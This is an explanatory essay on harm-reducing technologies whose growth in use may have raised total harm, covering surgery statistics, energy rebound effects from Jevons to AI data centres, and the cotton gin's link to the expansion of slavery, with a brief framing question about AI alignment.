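# Harm-reducing technologies that enlarged the harm they targeted, and whether AI alignment could do the same

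## Harm per use and total harm

Many technologies make an activity less harmful each time someone does it. A filter takes some of the tar out of cigarette smoke, an efficient engine burns less coal for the same work, and a levee keeps most floods off the land behind it. Total harm usually falls too, but in some cases it seems to have risen because use grew, moved to more dangerous places or changed in kind. AI alignment, the methods that make an AI model act as its developer intends, might also increase total harm, since a company can release a well-behaved model more widely than a badly behaved one.

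Gallbladder surgery in Maryland is a small example of the problem. Around 1989 surgeons began to remove gallbladders through a few small cuts, using a camera, instead of through one large cut. *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland* (1994) reports, based on discharge records from all 54 of the state's acute care hospitals, that the share of gallbladder patients who died in hospital fell by a third, from 0.84 per cent in 1989 to 0.56 per cent in 1992. Over roughly the same years the rate of operations rose by 28 per cent, and the total number of deaths did not change significantly.

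### The break-even rule

The harm that a technology is meant, or said, to reduce is the targeted harm. Its total is a simple product:

total harm = harm per use × amount of use

If a technology cuts harm per use by a share r and use then grows to g times its old level, total harm becomes (1 − r) × g times what it was. Total harm therefore rises only if g is greater than 1/(1 − r).

For example, if harm per use falls by 60 per cent, from 10 units to 4, while use rises from 100 to 300, total harm rises from 1,000 units to 1,200. Total harm would have stayed at 1,000 if use had risen only to 250, which is 1/0.4, or 2.5, times the old level.

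| Cut in harm per use | Use must exceed this multiple of its old level |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 33% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

Tobacco researchers call this curve the risk/use equilibrium. A figure in *Ethical considerations of e-cigarette use for tobacco harm reduction* illustrates it with a product that kills all 100 of its users. A product that is 90 per cent less dangerous would kill as many people if 1,000 used it.

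The growth in use needed to cancel a cut in harm per use rises steeply with the size of the cut. Modest growth can cancel a 10 per cent cut, but a 99 per cent cut is very hard to cancel, and for a common activity it may be impossible. If a third of adults already do something, the number of adults doing it can at most triple. The technologies most at risk of increasing total harm are those that modestly reduce the harm per use of an activity with a lot of room to grow.

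In Maryland the operation rate grew by 28 per cent, less than the 50 per cent at which total deaths would have broken even. These figures imply about 15 per cent fewer deaths, which is probably compatible with the finding of no significant change. Maryland had just under five million people, so these rates imply only about sixty deaths a year, and a 15 per cent drop in so small a number is hard to distinguish from chance.

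### When new uses differ from old ones

The break-even rule applies only when an added use does as much harm as an existing one. More generally, total harm rises when the added uses do more harm than the technology prevents in existing uses. In the worked example, the technology prevents 600 units of harm. It takes 150 added uses to offset that reduction if each does 4 units of harm, but only 86 if they happen in more dangerous conditions and do 7 units each.

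New users can also be at lower risk than existing ones, which lowers the average harm per use. The Maryland patients who had the new operation tended to be younger than those who had the old one, and fewer of them had an acutely inflamed gallbladder. If the extra patients were mostly like this, part of the fall in the average death rate came from operating on healthier people. After statistical adjustment, the new operation still looked much safer, with about a fifth of the old one's odds of death.

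The number of users can be a poor guide to harm. *Setting Goals for Drug Policy* (Caulkins and Reuter, 1997) reports that US hospital emergency rooms recorded many more cocaine cases during a period when far fewer people said in surveys that they used the drug. In 1991, fewer than 4 per cent of the past year's users said they had sought emergency help for their drug use. That small group could grow while the much larger number of light users shrank.

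Users may also respond to the technology itself. Following the drug policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter, the Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001) splits the amount of use into intensity per user and the number of users, and multiplies both by harmfulness per use to get total harm. It warns that these factors are not independent. When an activity seems less dangerous, more people may start, fewer may stop, some who had stopped may return, and those who carry on may do more of it.

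People respond to the danger they perceive, so total harm can rise without a large increase in use. Suppose everyone believes harm per use has fallen from 10 to 4, but careless use has brought it back up to 6. If use then doubles from 100 to 200, total harm rises from 1,000 to 1,200.

Painted pedestrian crossings may be an example. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, describes a five-year comparison in which drivers hit 177 people in 400 painted crossings and 31 people in 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but the risk per pedestrian was also about twice as high. Evans thinks the paint made pedestrians feel safer than the drivers' behaviour justified, and regards the evidence as clear. That seems too strong, because engineers do not choose at random which crossings to paint, and the ones they chose may have been more dangerous to begin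 with.

The original product usually stays on sale after a safer substitute appears, which further complicates the substitute's effect on total harm. *Harm Reduction* (Cawley and Dragone, 2023) models this for addictive goods such as cigarettes and e-cigarettes. Some users switch to the less harmful good, and their health harm falls. Others switch when they would otherwise have quit, some abstainers take up the substitute, and in the worst case a few of those abstainers move on to the original. In the model, whether total harm rises or falls depends on how enjoyable and addictive the substitute is and how readily it replaces the original. The model is theoretical, so it gives the conditions under which each side of the e-cigarette dispute would be right but does not establish which conditions hold.

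Some safety measures seem to leave users little to do differently. The Institute of Medicine mentions Scottish pubs that served drinks in glass that crumbled instead of shattering, to limit injuries from fights. The glass is unlikely to lead people to start more fights.

### Partial offset, full offset and backfire

Evans has a convenient way of putting all these outcomes on one scale. Engineers first estimate how much a measure would reduce harm if nobody changed their behaviour. The actual reduction is then

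actual reduction = (1 + f) × expected reduction

where f stands for the response of users. If f is zero, the measure works exactly as the engineers expected. Between 0 and −1 there is a partial offset: changed behaviour cancels some of the reduction, and total harm still falls. At −1 the offset is full and total harm stays where it was. Below −1 the measure backfires, and total harm ends up higher than it would have been without it. Evans also allows for values above zero, where people become more careful and the measure does better than expected.

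The same scale can measure the effect of growth in use. In Maryland the expected reduction was 33 per cent and the calculated reduction was 15 per cent, so f was about −0.56. Growth in operations offset a little over half of the expected saving, and energy economists would call this share the rebound effect. In the worked example, an expected 60 per cent reduction became a 20 per cent increase, so f was −1.33.

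No one really observes a full offset, which is the boundary between a partial offset and a backfire. As Evans points out, researchers can never show that a measure had no effect, only that its effect was smaller than some amount. Reports that a technology "made no difference" are therefore often consistent with anything from a useful partial offset to a mild backfire.

### Three tests for a claim of backfire

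Anyone who claims that a harm-reducing technology backfired needs a yes to each of these questions:

1. Did the people who made, sold or promoted the technology aim it at this harm?
2. Was total harm higher than it would have been without the technology?
3. Did the technology cause the excess?

Asking what harm a technology was meant to reduce helps distinguish backfires, in which that harm grows, from side effects, which are harms of another kind. People often confuse the two. In the 1930s refrigerator makers replaced poisonous or flammable coolants with chlorofluorocarbons, which were neither. Fewer families died from leaking refrigerators, as the makers had intended, but decades later chemists discovered that these gases destroy the ozone layer, a grave side effect. The Institute of Medicine gives a milder example in American fuel economy standards, which led to lighter cars that protected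 their occupants less well.

Most claims are weakest in their comparison with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the technology. A rise in total harm over time is not enough to show that a technology backfired. In the worked example, total harm rose from 1,000 to 1,200 units. If use would have doubled to 200 even without the technology, at the old 10 units each, total harm would have reached 2,000, so the technology prevented 800 units. It backfired only if use would otherwise have stayed below 120. A technology can also do damage while total harm falls every year, if harm was already falling for other reasons and the technology slowed the fall.

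Researchers cannot observe how much harm would have occurred without a technology. They estimate it from earlier trends or from places without the technology, so they can mistake the effects of other changes for the technology's own. Evans discusses a motorcycle helmet law in Anambra State, Nigeria. Deaths rose from 5 in the two years before the law to 18 in the two years after it, and the death rate per registered motorcycle rose by 171 per cent. These figures are weak evidence that the law increased deaths, because the counts are very small, officials may have become better at recording casualties, and much larger bodies of data on helmet laws suggest the opposite. Evans marks this example with a question mark. A convincing case also needs some evidence of the mechanism, such as signs that the people who took up the technology were the ones who changed their behaviour.

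"Backfire" describes what happened to one harm, so a technology that backfired may still have been worth having. Growth in use usually brings benefits that a count of harm leaves out. Even if deaths from gallbladder surgery in Maryland had risen slightly, many more patients would have been free of painful gallstones. How far to count such benefits is partly a moral question. Caulkins and Reuter observe that a strict utilitarian would include the pleasure of casual drug use, and might regard the steep decline in such use in the United States after 1980 as a failure. Most people would not go that far.

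### Why the claim needs evidence

The classic treatment of the subject is *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), by the sociologist Robert K. Merton. Merton wrote that people may fail to anticipate consequences because they lack knowledge or make errors, for example by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may also want the immediate result so much that they do not look further, or hold values that forbid them to do so. A public prediction can also change behaviour and so defeat itself. Merton warned that unforeseen consequences are not always undesirable. He also named two difficulties that underlie the tests above. It is hard to establish which consequences an action caused and what the actors originally wanted, since people revise their stated aims afterwards, like a thrown rider who claims that he was simply dismounting.

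The argument's appeal is a further reason for caution. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), a lecture by the economist Albert Hirschman, collected two centuries of claims that a reform would produce the opposite of its aim. Hirschman called this argument the perversity thesis and expanded the lecture into the book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). Critics of the English Poor Laws called them the "arch-creator of distress" in 1833, and Charles Murray made much the same charge against American welfare programmes in 1984. Opponents of the French Revolution and of universal suffrage also used the argument. Hirschman considered it a favourite of the right, though *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) notes that the left uses it as well.

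Hirschman accepted that perverse effects exist but thought them much rarer than the rhetoric implies. He expected side effects to usually offset only part of a measure's benefit. Seat belts, in his view, may make some drivers less watchful but are unlikely to raise the total number of fatal accidents. He offered no count of cases to support this judgement, but he had checked one. Most local accounts held that a Colombian land reform of 1936, meant to turn tenants into owners, had only led landowners to evict them. When Hirschman went through the historical record, he found that the law had done a fair amount of good. He also pointed out that welcome side effects attract little attention, and that actions with hardly any side effects attract none. A list of famous backfires is therefore a poor guide to how often technologies backfire.

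Accepting the argument too readily also does harm. The critics of the Poor Laws won in 1834, and Parliament made the workhouse the only form of relief, under conditions harsh enough to deter anyone from asking for it. The results discredited the perversity thesis in England for decades.

Hirschman's best reason for expecting backfire to be rare is that policy-makers usually proceed in small, repeated steps, so they have a good chance of noticing a perverse effect and correcting it. This reasoning is weaker when the harm takes decades to appear, when it falls on people nobody is counting, or when those who profit from the growth in use also control the evidence.

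## How energy efficiency can raise energy use

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would lead Britain to burn more of it. Coal powered British industry, and Jevons feared that growth would stop when the cheap coal ran out. A common reply, for which he cited Waterston's *Cyclopaedia of Commerce* (1847), was that engineers would get more and more work out of each ton. There was room to improve, since by Jevons's account a good engine of the day did at most about a sixth of the work its coal could in theory do. But he thought it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect more economical use to reduce consumption.

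### Jevons's evidence

Jevons relied mainly on the history of the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". John Smeaton later nearly doubled the efficiency of a better design, which made it profitable, and James Watt raised efficiency much further. Each improvement made steam worth using for jobs that people had left to horses, wind or water, or had not done at all. In 1769 an average engine raised 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot for each bushel of coal. The best engines of 1850 raised 80 million, about fourteen times as much, and by then steam drove much of British industry.

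Jevons's clearest figures come from Scottish ironworks. Ironmasters there cut the coal needed for a ton of iron from seven tons to about two by blowing hot air into their furnaces instead of cold. Between 1830 and 1863, their yearly output rose from 37,500 tons to 1,160,000. Coal use therefore rose from 262,500 tons to 2,320,000, which Jevons called a tenfold increase, though his figures give 8.8. By the break-even rule, this cut saves coal only if output grows less than 3.5-fold, and output grew about 31-fold.

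Without the hot blast, at the old rate of seven tons of coal per ton of iron, the coal burned in 1863 would have made about 331,000 tons of iron. The hot blast therefore raised coal use only if Scottish output would otherwise have stayed below that level, nearly nine times the output of 1830. It probably would have, but output might have grown past it anyway, since Scotland had good ore of its own and railway builders wanted much more iron in any case. The effect on coal use in Britain as a whole is harder to judge, because Scottish works took some of their trade from ironworks elsewhere, but their cheap iron also went into new engines that burned coal.

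Jevons limited his claim to industry. Households burned about a third of the coal, and he accepted that if families made do with smaller fires, most of what they saved would remain for later generations.

The steam engine is also a doubtful example of a harm-reducing technology. Savery, Watt and their successors wanted to sell engines, and lower fuel bills attracted customers. Other people hoped the savings would make the nation's coal last longer. Modern efficiency policy is a better example, because governments adopt it to cut energy use and emissions. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reports that planners expect efficiency to supply up to 40 per cent of the intended reduction in greenhouse gas emissions over two decades.

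In 1936, John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", as *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2001) recounts. Ecological economists now call the argument's central claim the Jevons paradox and still disagree about how often it holds.

### When the savings disappear

People want warmth, light and transport rather than energy itself. Economists call these things energy services, and efficiency affects both the energy they need and what they cost:

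energy used = amount of service ÷ efficiency

price of the service = price of energy ÷ efficiency

Doubling efficiency halves the energy needed for each unit of the service, but it also halves the price, so people use more. How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity is a constant e, use of the service grows in proportion to efficiency^e, and energy use changes in proportion to

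efficiency^(e − 1)

Each one per cent gain in efficiency therefore changes energy use by about (e − 1) per cent. Energy use falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The table gives the results of doubling efficiency, as percentages of the old level.

| Price elasticity | Use of the service | Energy use | Rebound effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 123% | 62% | 23% |
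| 0.5 | 141% | 71% | 41% |
| 1 | 200% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.4 | 264% | 132% | 164% |

With an elasticity of 0.3, energy use falls by 38 per cent instead of the expected 50, so growth in use cancels about 23 per cent of the expected saving. For small gains in efficiency, the rebound effect is almost equal to the elasticity, so economists often use drivers' measured response to petrol prices as an estimate of rebound.

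The arithmetic assumes that energy is the only cost of the service. If fuel makes up a quarter of the cost of a journey, and the car and the traveller's time make up the rest, doubling fuel efficiency cuts the total cost by only an eighth. A small gain in efficiency would then raise fuel use only if the elasticity of travel with respect to its full cost were above 4. Backfire is therefore most likely where energy is a large part of the cost and people want far more of the service than they can afford. Both were true of early steam pumps, whereas a family that already keeps its house warm has little use for more heat, however cheap it becomes.

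### From one household to the whole economy

So far the calculation covers only direct rebound, meaning extra use of the more efficient service. Money saved on one service can also pay for energy used elsewhere, which economists call indirect rebound. The UK Energy Research Centre's *An assessment of the evidence for economy-wide energy savings* gives the example of a family that insulates its loft and spends the savings on a holiday overseas. Firms also pass on savings through lower prices. Sorrell (2011), an energy economist at the University of Sussex, traces a chain in which an efficient steel plant leads to cheaper steel, then cheaper cars, then more driving.

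Energy prices also respond. If American cars need less petrol, the world price of oil falls and other people buy more. For a small improvement, the share of the saving lost in this way is

elasticity of demand ÷ (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply)

where the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which producers cut output when the price falls by one per cent. With a demand elasticity of 0.4 and a supply elasticity of 1, the loss is 29 per cent. With 0.6 and 0.2 it is 75 per cent. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give almost the same figures and think 20 to 30 per cent most likely for oil, because producers adjust their output a good deal in the long run. The fall in price cannot cause backfire by itself, since the price stays down only while the world uses less oil.

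Most claims of backfire depend on economic growth. Using energy more efficiently makes an economy more productive, which helps it grow, and a larger economy needs more energy. In 1980 the economist Daniel Khazzoom argued that higher use could cancel the savings from efficiency standards for cars and appliances, and Leonard Brookes made a similar case for whole economies. Harry Saunders (1992) combined their claims as the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate, which holds that if energy prices do not otherwise change, efficiency gains raise energy use above what it would have been without them.

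Saunders examined the postulate in a standard model of economic growth, in which firms combine capital, labour and energy. In a simple version of this model, firms always spend the same share of their income on energy. If that share is 5 per cent, and capital, labour and the price of energy stay fixed, a one per cent gain in energy efficiency raises output by about 0.05 per cent. Spending on energy rises in proportion to output, so energy use also rises by about 0.05 per cent, which is a rebound of about 105 per cent.

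The backfire in this example follows entirely from assuming a fixed share. If firms could only use energy in fixed proportions with machines and workers, the model would give no rebound. Gillingham and colleagues object that almost any result is possible under some assumptions. They expect the growth effect to be small, because in practice firms can rarely replace workers or machines with energy. Saunders later fitted a model to Swedish data going back to 1850 and estimated a rebound of 50 to 60 per cent, well short of backfire.

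### What researchers find in households

Researchers mostly find modest rebounds in households. In *The Rebound Effect*, a large review for the UK Energy Research Centre, Sorrell (2007) estimated that the direct effect was generally less than 30 per cent for heating, cooling and car travel in rich countries. Sorrell considered the case for widespread backfire suggestive but not conclusive.

Gillingham and colleagues selected studies with relatively strong methods, such as experiments and comparisons of the same households over time. Most of the elasticities imply a direct rebound of 5 to 25 per cent. The rebound was about 12 per cent for household electricity in Connecticut and 23 per cent for drivers of new cars in California. German drivers responded about twice as strongly as the Californians, perhaps because they had better public transport and more expensive petrol. Including spending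 on other goods, the total rebound is usually 20 to 40 per cent.

In a field trial, the economist Lucas Davis studied households that received efficient washing machines. They washed only slightly more clothes (an elasticity of 0.06 with respect to the cost of a wash), and they did so by running fuller loads. A Mexican government programme that helped households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones had much worse results. Electricity use fell by only 7 per cent in homes that replaced a refrigerator, and it rose in homes that replaced an air conditioner.

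The air conditioner subsidy is a fairly clear case of a policy that increased the energy use it was meant to reduce. It is weaker evidence about the effect of efficiency itself, because the new machines may also have been quieter or otherwise better, and the subsidy left families with more money to spend.

### What researchers find in whole economies

Economy-wide estimates are larger and much less certain. Brockway and colleagues reviewed 21 studies that simulate how all the industries and households in an economy respond to one another's prices. Each study compares simulated energy use with and without an efficiency gain. The average rebound was 58 per cent, but results ranged from about 12 per cent to more than 200 depending on the assumptions. Rebound was above 100 per cent in one model of Scotland but about 30 per cent in a similar model of the United Kingdom, largely because Scotland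 exports so much electricity to its neighbours.

The average rebound in twelve other studies, which used different methods, was 71 per cent. A few of their results are hard to believe, including one of minus 2,716 per cent for Brazil.

Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2019), in *Macroeconomic Time-Series Evidence That Energy Efficiency Improvements Do Not Save Energy*, tried to rely on fewer assumptions. Using American data from 1973 to 2016, they built a statistical model that predicted energy use, energy prices and GDP from the recent past of all three. They treated drops in energy use that neither prices nor GDP explained as efficiency gains, then calculated how energy use usually changed afterwards. After four years the saving had more or less vanished, so rebound was about 100 per cent.

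Later studies using related methods produced similar estimates. Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2021) accounted for many more economic influences and estimated rebounds of 78 to 101 per cent after two years in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, let the relationships change over time and found a rebound close to 100 per cent in the United States, with the savings gone within about three years.

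The calculation is weak because it treats unexplained drops in energy use as efficiency gains. A mild winter also lowers energy use, and when use returns to normal the next year, the calculation counts the return as rebound. Bruns and colleagues isolated the drops in four ways and got similar results, but all four share this weakness. They also found that the drops had no clear effect on GDP or energy prices. If the savings vanished because efficiency made the economy grow, GDP should have risen, so the cause of such a large rebound remains unclear.

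Some historical evidence points to large rebounds. Arthur van Benthem found that developing countries now use about as much energy per unit of GDP as rich countries did at the same level of income, even though the cars and appliances on sale today are far more efficient. Rebound may be what offset those savings, but other changes, such as the movement of heavy industry to poorer countries, could have had the same effect.

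Fawcett, in *Identifying the limits of the rebound effect*, accepts that rebound is real but thinks claims about its size go far beyond the evidence. Gillingham and colleagues object more specifically that efficiency's effect on energy use is hard to isolate. Both have risen for a century, but so have incomes and the quality of what people buy, and nobody can observe how much energy people would have used without the efficiency gains.

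Household and economy-wide estimates differ partly because researchers count different effects. Household researchers usually follow one service for a few years and ignore effects on energy prices, wages and other industries. Researchers who study whole economies try to include all of these, but they also tend to assume that efficiency costs nothing, which raises their estimates of rebound. Only one of the 21 simulations in Brockway and colleagues' review included the cost of efficient equipment in its main estimates. Efficient equipment often costs more, which leaves buyers with less to spend on other things. Bruns and colleagues expect rules that require expensive, efficient equipment to save even more energy than engineers predict.

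The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Gillingham and colleagues doubt that total rebound usually exceeds 60 per cent, while Brockway and colleagues think it may exceed 50. Either figure would cancel much, but not all, of the expected energy saving. The methods behind the estimates near 100 per cent are not precise enough to distinguish a small saving from a mild backfire.

### Two centuries of lighting

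Lighting is probably the best long-run example of energy use growing despite gains in efficiency. In *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (2006), the economic historians Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson reconstructed the price and use of artificial light in Britain from records of candles, gas, oil and electricity. Between 1800 and 2000, the price of a unit of light fell to less than one three-thousandth of its starting level, while light use rose about 6,500-fold per person and about 25,000-fold in total. Lamps became roughly 700 times as efficient over the same period, so the energy used for lighting grew about 35-fold.

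Income per person rose about fifteenfold over the same period, the population grew, and fuel became cheaper, all of which also contributed to this growth. Fouquet and Pearson tried to separate these influences from efficiency in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012). They estimated that the price elasticity of demand for lighting rose to about 1.7 in the late nineteenth century and fell well below 1 during the twentieth.

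If those estimates are right, better lamps raised energy use in Victorian Britain, when most homes were still dim, and reduced it later, when people already had most of the light they wanted. The estimates are uncertain because Fouquet and Pearson had to infer much of the early use of light from patchy records.

### AI computing

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that came close to the best American ones and, by the company's account, took far less computing power to develop. Many investors concluded that the industry would need fewer chips and less electricity. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and shares in American power companies also fell. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, invoked the Jevons paradox and predicted that use of AI would soar as it became more efficient. Microsoft sells computing power, so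 Nadella had a commercial interest in this prediction, but spending on AI chips and data centres kept growing through 2025.

Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford use a similar argument to warn about rebound in AI in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025). They point out that the usual figures for the energy used by a model or a query leave out the growth in use that efficiency makes possible. They explain how rebound could happen but do not estimate its size.

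Energy per query has fallen. Google engineers reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, one thirty-third of the figure a year earlier. Yet Google's data centres used 27 per cent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) puts electricity use by data centres worldwide at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, after several years of growth at about 12 per cent a year. The agency projected that this would reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030.

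These figures are compatible with backfire but do not establish it. AI is only part of what data centres do. A median text prompt is also a poor guide to average use, because generating video or working through a long task takes far more energy. Companies would also have built some of the new data centres even if efficiency had not improved, because newer models can do more.

Backfire is still more plausible for AI than for home heating. Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of AI, which would normally limit rebound, but a model that needs less computation also saves expensive chip time, so its whole running cost falls. Much of today's use would also have been too expensive at the efficiency of a few years ago, as pumping water was with Savery's engine. But the engineers who made AI more efficient, like those who improved the steam engine, were mostly trying to cut costs, so efficient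 AI models would be a harm-reducing technology only to the extent that somebody promotes them as a way to save energy.

### What taxes and caps change

Direct rebound happens because efficiency makes a service cheaper, so a tax that keeps the service's price from falling can prevent it. If efficiency doubles and a tax doubles the price of energy, heating a room costs the same as before. People have no new reason to heat more rooms, and energy use falls by half.

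Offsetting indirect rebound requires a higher tax. Santetti describes Kulmer and Seebauer's model of Austrian households who use fossil fuels 10 per cent more efficiently. The total rebound is 65 per cent, with direct effects of only 8 to 12 per cent, and offsetting all of it takes a 43 per cent tax on fossil fuels. Spending the tax revenue also uses energy, so the outcome depends on what the government does with it.

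A cap limits total fuel use directly. If a government issues a fixed number of permits to burn fuel and enforces the limit, efficient engines cannot push fuel use above it. They make the permits cheaper instead, so they also cannot bring fuel use below the cap unless the government issues fewer permits. A national cap does not bind other countries, which may burn more if the world price of fuel falls.

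Gillingham and colleagues warn against policies designed only to suppress rebound. People benefit from extra warmth or travel, so rebound leaves society worse off only when the added harm outweighs those benefits. This is a reason to tax or cap the harm itself, which can differ from energy use. Brockway and colleagues cite a model of Swedish households in which efficiency gains reduced energy use, despite a rebound of about 40 per cent, but increased carbon emissions. The electricity they saved had produced little carbon. A tax on all energy would fall on that electricity too, whereas a carbon tax would fall mainly on the fuels that cause the emissions.

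## How labour-saving machines raised the demand for labour

A machine that saves labour usually speeds up only one step in making something. When that step becomes cheaper, people make more of the product, and each extra unit still needs workers at the other steps. Demand for their labour can then grow by more than the machine saved. Removing a bottleneck, a slow step that limits output, often makes another step the bottleneck.

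### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bale of cotton takes 40 days of field work and 60 days of ginning (separating the fibre from the seeds). A new gin cuts the ginning to one day, and output grows tenfold.

| Days of work | One bale, old method | One bale, with the gin | Ten bales, with the gin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginning | 60 | 1 | 10 |
| Field work | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| Total | 100 | 41 | 410 |

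Each bale now takes 59 per cent less work. By the break-even rule, total labour rises if output grows more than 2.4-fold. Field labour rises if output grows at all, because the gin doesn't reduce the field work per bale.

A better gin would hardly change this, because a machine can save only the labour of the task it does. Even if ginning took no labour, each bale would still need 40 days of field work, so 2.5-fold growth in output would cancel the whole saving.

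Cheaper ginning alone would rarely make output grow tenfold. For that to happen, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 2.6 if labour were the only cost. Usually something else, such as new customers or new land, adds to the growth.

More demand for labour tends to help free workers, who can bargain for higher wages. Enslaved people could not, so when their work became more valuable, their owners collected the gain and had more reason to keep them enslaved.

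### Gins before and after Whitney

The best-known case is the cotton gin that Eli Whitney built in Georgia in 1793. Most of the popular story about it is wrong or doubtful. In that story, enslaved workers had to pull the seeds out of cotton with their fingers, Whitney invented a machine to spare them the work, and slavery, which had been dying out, revived.

Farmers away from the coast could grow only Upland cotton, whose short fibres cling to fuzzy seeds. Sea Island cotton, which grew mainly near the shore, was easier to clean because it had longer fibres and smooth seeds. *Development of the Cotton Gin* (Hughs, Holt and colleagues, 2020) describes the churka, an old Asian device with two rollers that pull the fibre through a gap too narrow for the seeds. American colonists had churkas by 1750, and according to Hughs and colleagues, the cotton they cleaned with them until about 1786 was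 Upland. New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Cotton Gins* instead repeats the older view that the churka was useless on Upland cotton.

The historian Angela Lakwete did most to correct the popular story, in *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003). She argues that roller gins supplied enough good fibre for the textile makers of the time. Most planters used a foot gin, whose treadle left both hands free to feed in the cotton. In 1788 Joseph Eve introduced a self-feeding gin that ran on animal, wind or water power, but it was expensive and often went wrong.

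Whitney's gin instead used spikes on a turning wooden cylinder to pull the fibres through narrow slots, leaving the seeds behind, and a brush swept the fibres off the spikes. The worker had to stop regularly to dig out the seeds. In 1796 the mechanic Hodgen Holmes patented a version with circular saws that let the seeds drop out as it ran, and this saw gin became the industry standard.

Some people credit Holmes with the original idea. The Henry Ford's *hidden histories of the cotton gin* reports that President Washington signed an early claim by Holmes in March 1789. That date must be wrong, since Washington took office at the end of April.

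How much labour Whitney's gin saved depends on the method it replaced. The table combines daily rates from Hughs and colleagues with the usual figure for cleaning by hand. The foot gin's rate is Whitney's own estimate, given in AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning*.

| Method | Pounds of fibre per worker per day | Days to clean a 400-pound bale |
|---|---|---|
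| Fingers | 1 | 400 |
| Churka | 5 | 80 |
| Foot gin | 25 | 16 |
| Whitney's gin, turned by hand | 50 | 8 |

Whitney's gin was fifty times as fast as cleaning cotton by hand, but only about twice as fast as a foot gin. The real gain over the foot gin was probably larger, because foot gins needed skilled workers and may have been slower on fuzzy seeds. Larger saw gins soon exceeded 50 pounds, though AI Impacts found no credible early figure as high as 400 pounds per worker. It estimates, from rather unreliable records, that Whitney's gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend.

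### What Whitney wanted

*Correspondence of Eli Whitney* prints a letter of 11 September 1793 in which Whitney explained his plans to his father. He had gone south to teach, but the post turned out to pay fifty guineas a year instead of a hundred. Visitors to the plantation near Savannah where he was staying agreed that a fast gin would be "a great thing both to the Country and to the inventor". Whitney made a small model in about ten days, and someone offered him a hundred guineas for the rights. He gave up teaching and wrote that he would not now sell for ten thousand dollars.

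Whitney does not mention slavery in the letter. He wrote that his gin made the labour fifty times less "without throwing any class of People out of business", so he seems to have seen it as an advantage that the gin would not displace workers. He also compared the gin with "the old machines", which fits Lakwete's account better than the popular one.

Other documents are consistent with this. Hughs and colleagues quote a 1793 letter from Whitney to Thomas Jefferson, who handled patents as secretary of state, that describes the gin's output as the daily task of "one Negro", who usually finished by one in the afternoon. Whitney evidently assumed that enslaved people would run the machine. His patent application, *Cotton gin petition*, lists cleaner and more valuable cotton among the gin's benefits.

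Whitney and his business partner, Phineas Miller, planned to clean the planters' cotton and keep one pound in every three, according to Chronicles of America's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin*. Their income would therefore have grown with the crop. The plan failed because planters resented the charge and built their own copies of the gin.

Nothing in these sources supports the claim that Whitney meant to reduce enslaved labour, so the gin does not qualify as a technology intended to reduce harm. He wanted to make money from cotton by saving labour on one task. The gin is still a good case for studying the bottleneck mechanism because historians have unusually detailed records of what followed.

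### Cotton and slavery after 1793

American farmers grew about sixty times as much cotton in 1860 as in 1800 (Olmstead and Rhode, 2010, *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development*). The number of enslaved people grew much less, according to the census.

| Census | Enslaved people | Growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 697,681 | – |
| 1800 | 893,602 | 28% |
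| 1810 | 1,191,362 | 33% |
| 1820 | 1,538,022 | 29% |
| 1830 | 2,009,043 | 31% |
| 1840 | 2,487,355 | 24% |
| 1850 | 3,204,313 | 29% |
| 1860 | 3,953,760 | 23% |

The enslaved population grew 5.7-fold between 1790 and 1860, but its growth did not speed up as cotton boomed. Congress banned the import of enslaved Africans from 1808, and after that nearly all the growth came from births exceeding deaths. Engerman, Sutch and Wright, in *Slavery*, link a last wave of imports between 1793 and 1807 to the rise of cotton. Even so, *The Antebellum Slave Trade* (2020) reports that natural growth added more people than imports did in all but one decade of the period.

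Planters could not legally buy more people from abroad, so higher demand mainly changed where enslaved people lived, what work they did and what they cost. Cotton output per enslaved farm worker rose about fourfold between 1800 and 1860, so the number of these workers in cotton-growing counties must have risen well over tenfold. Some already lived in those counties when cotton growing began there, but many others were forced to move from older states. The number of enslaved people in Mississippi rose from 17,088 in 1810 to 436,631 in 1860, while the number in Virginia rose only from 392,516 to 490,865.

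*Quantitative Estimates of the United States Interregional Slave Trade, 1820–1860* (Pritchett, 2001) cites estimates of between 835,000 and more than a million enslaved people moved between regions from 1790 to 1860. Engerman and colleagues report that about half were moved by slave traders and half went with their owners. Either way, families could lose parents, children or partners for good.

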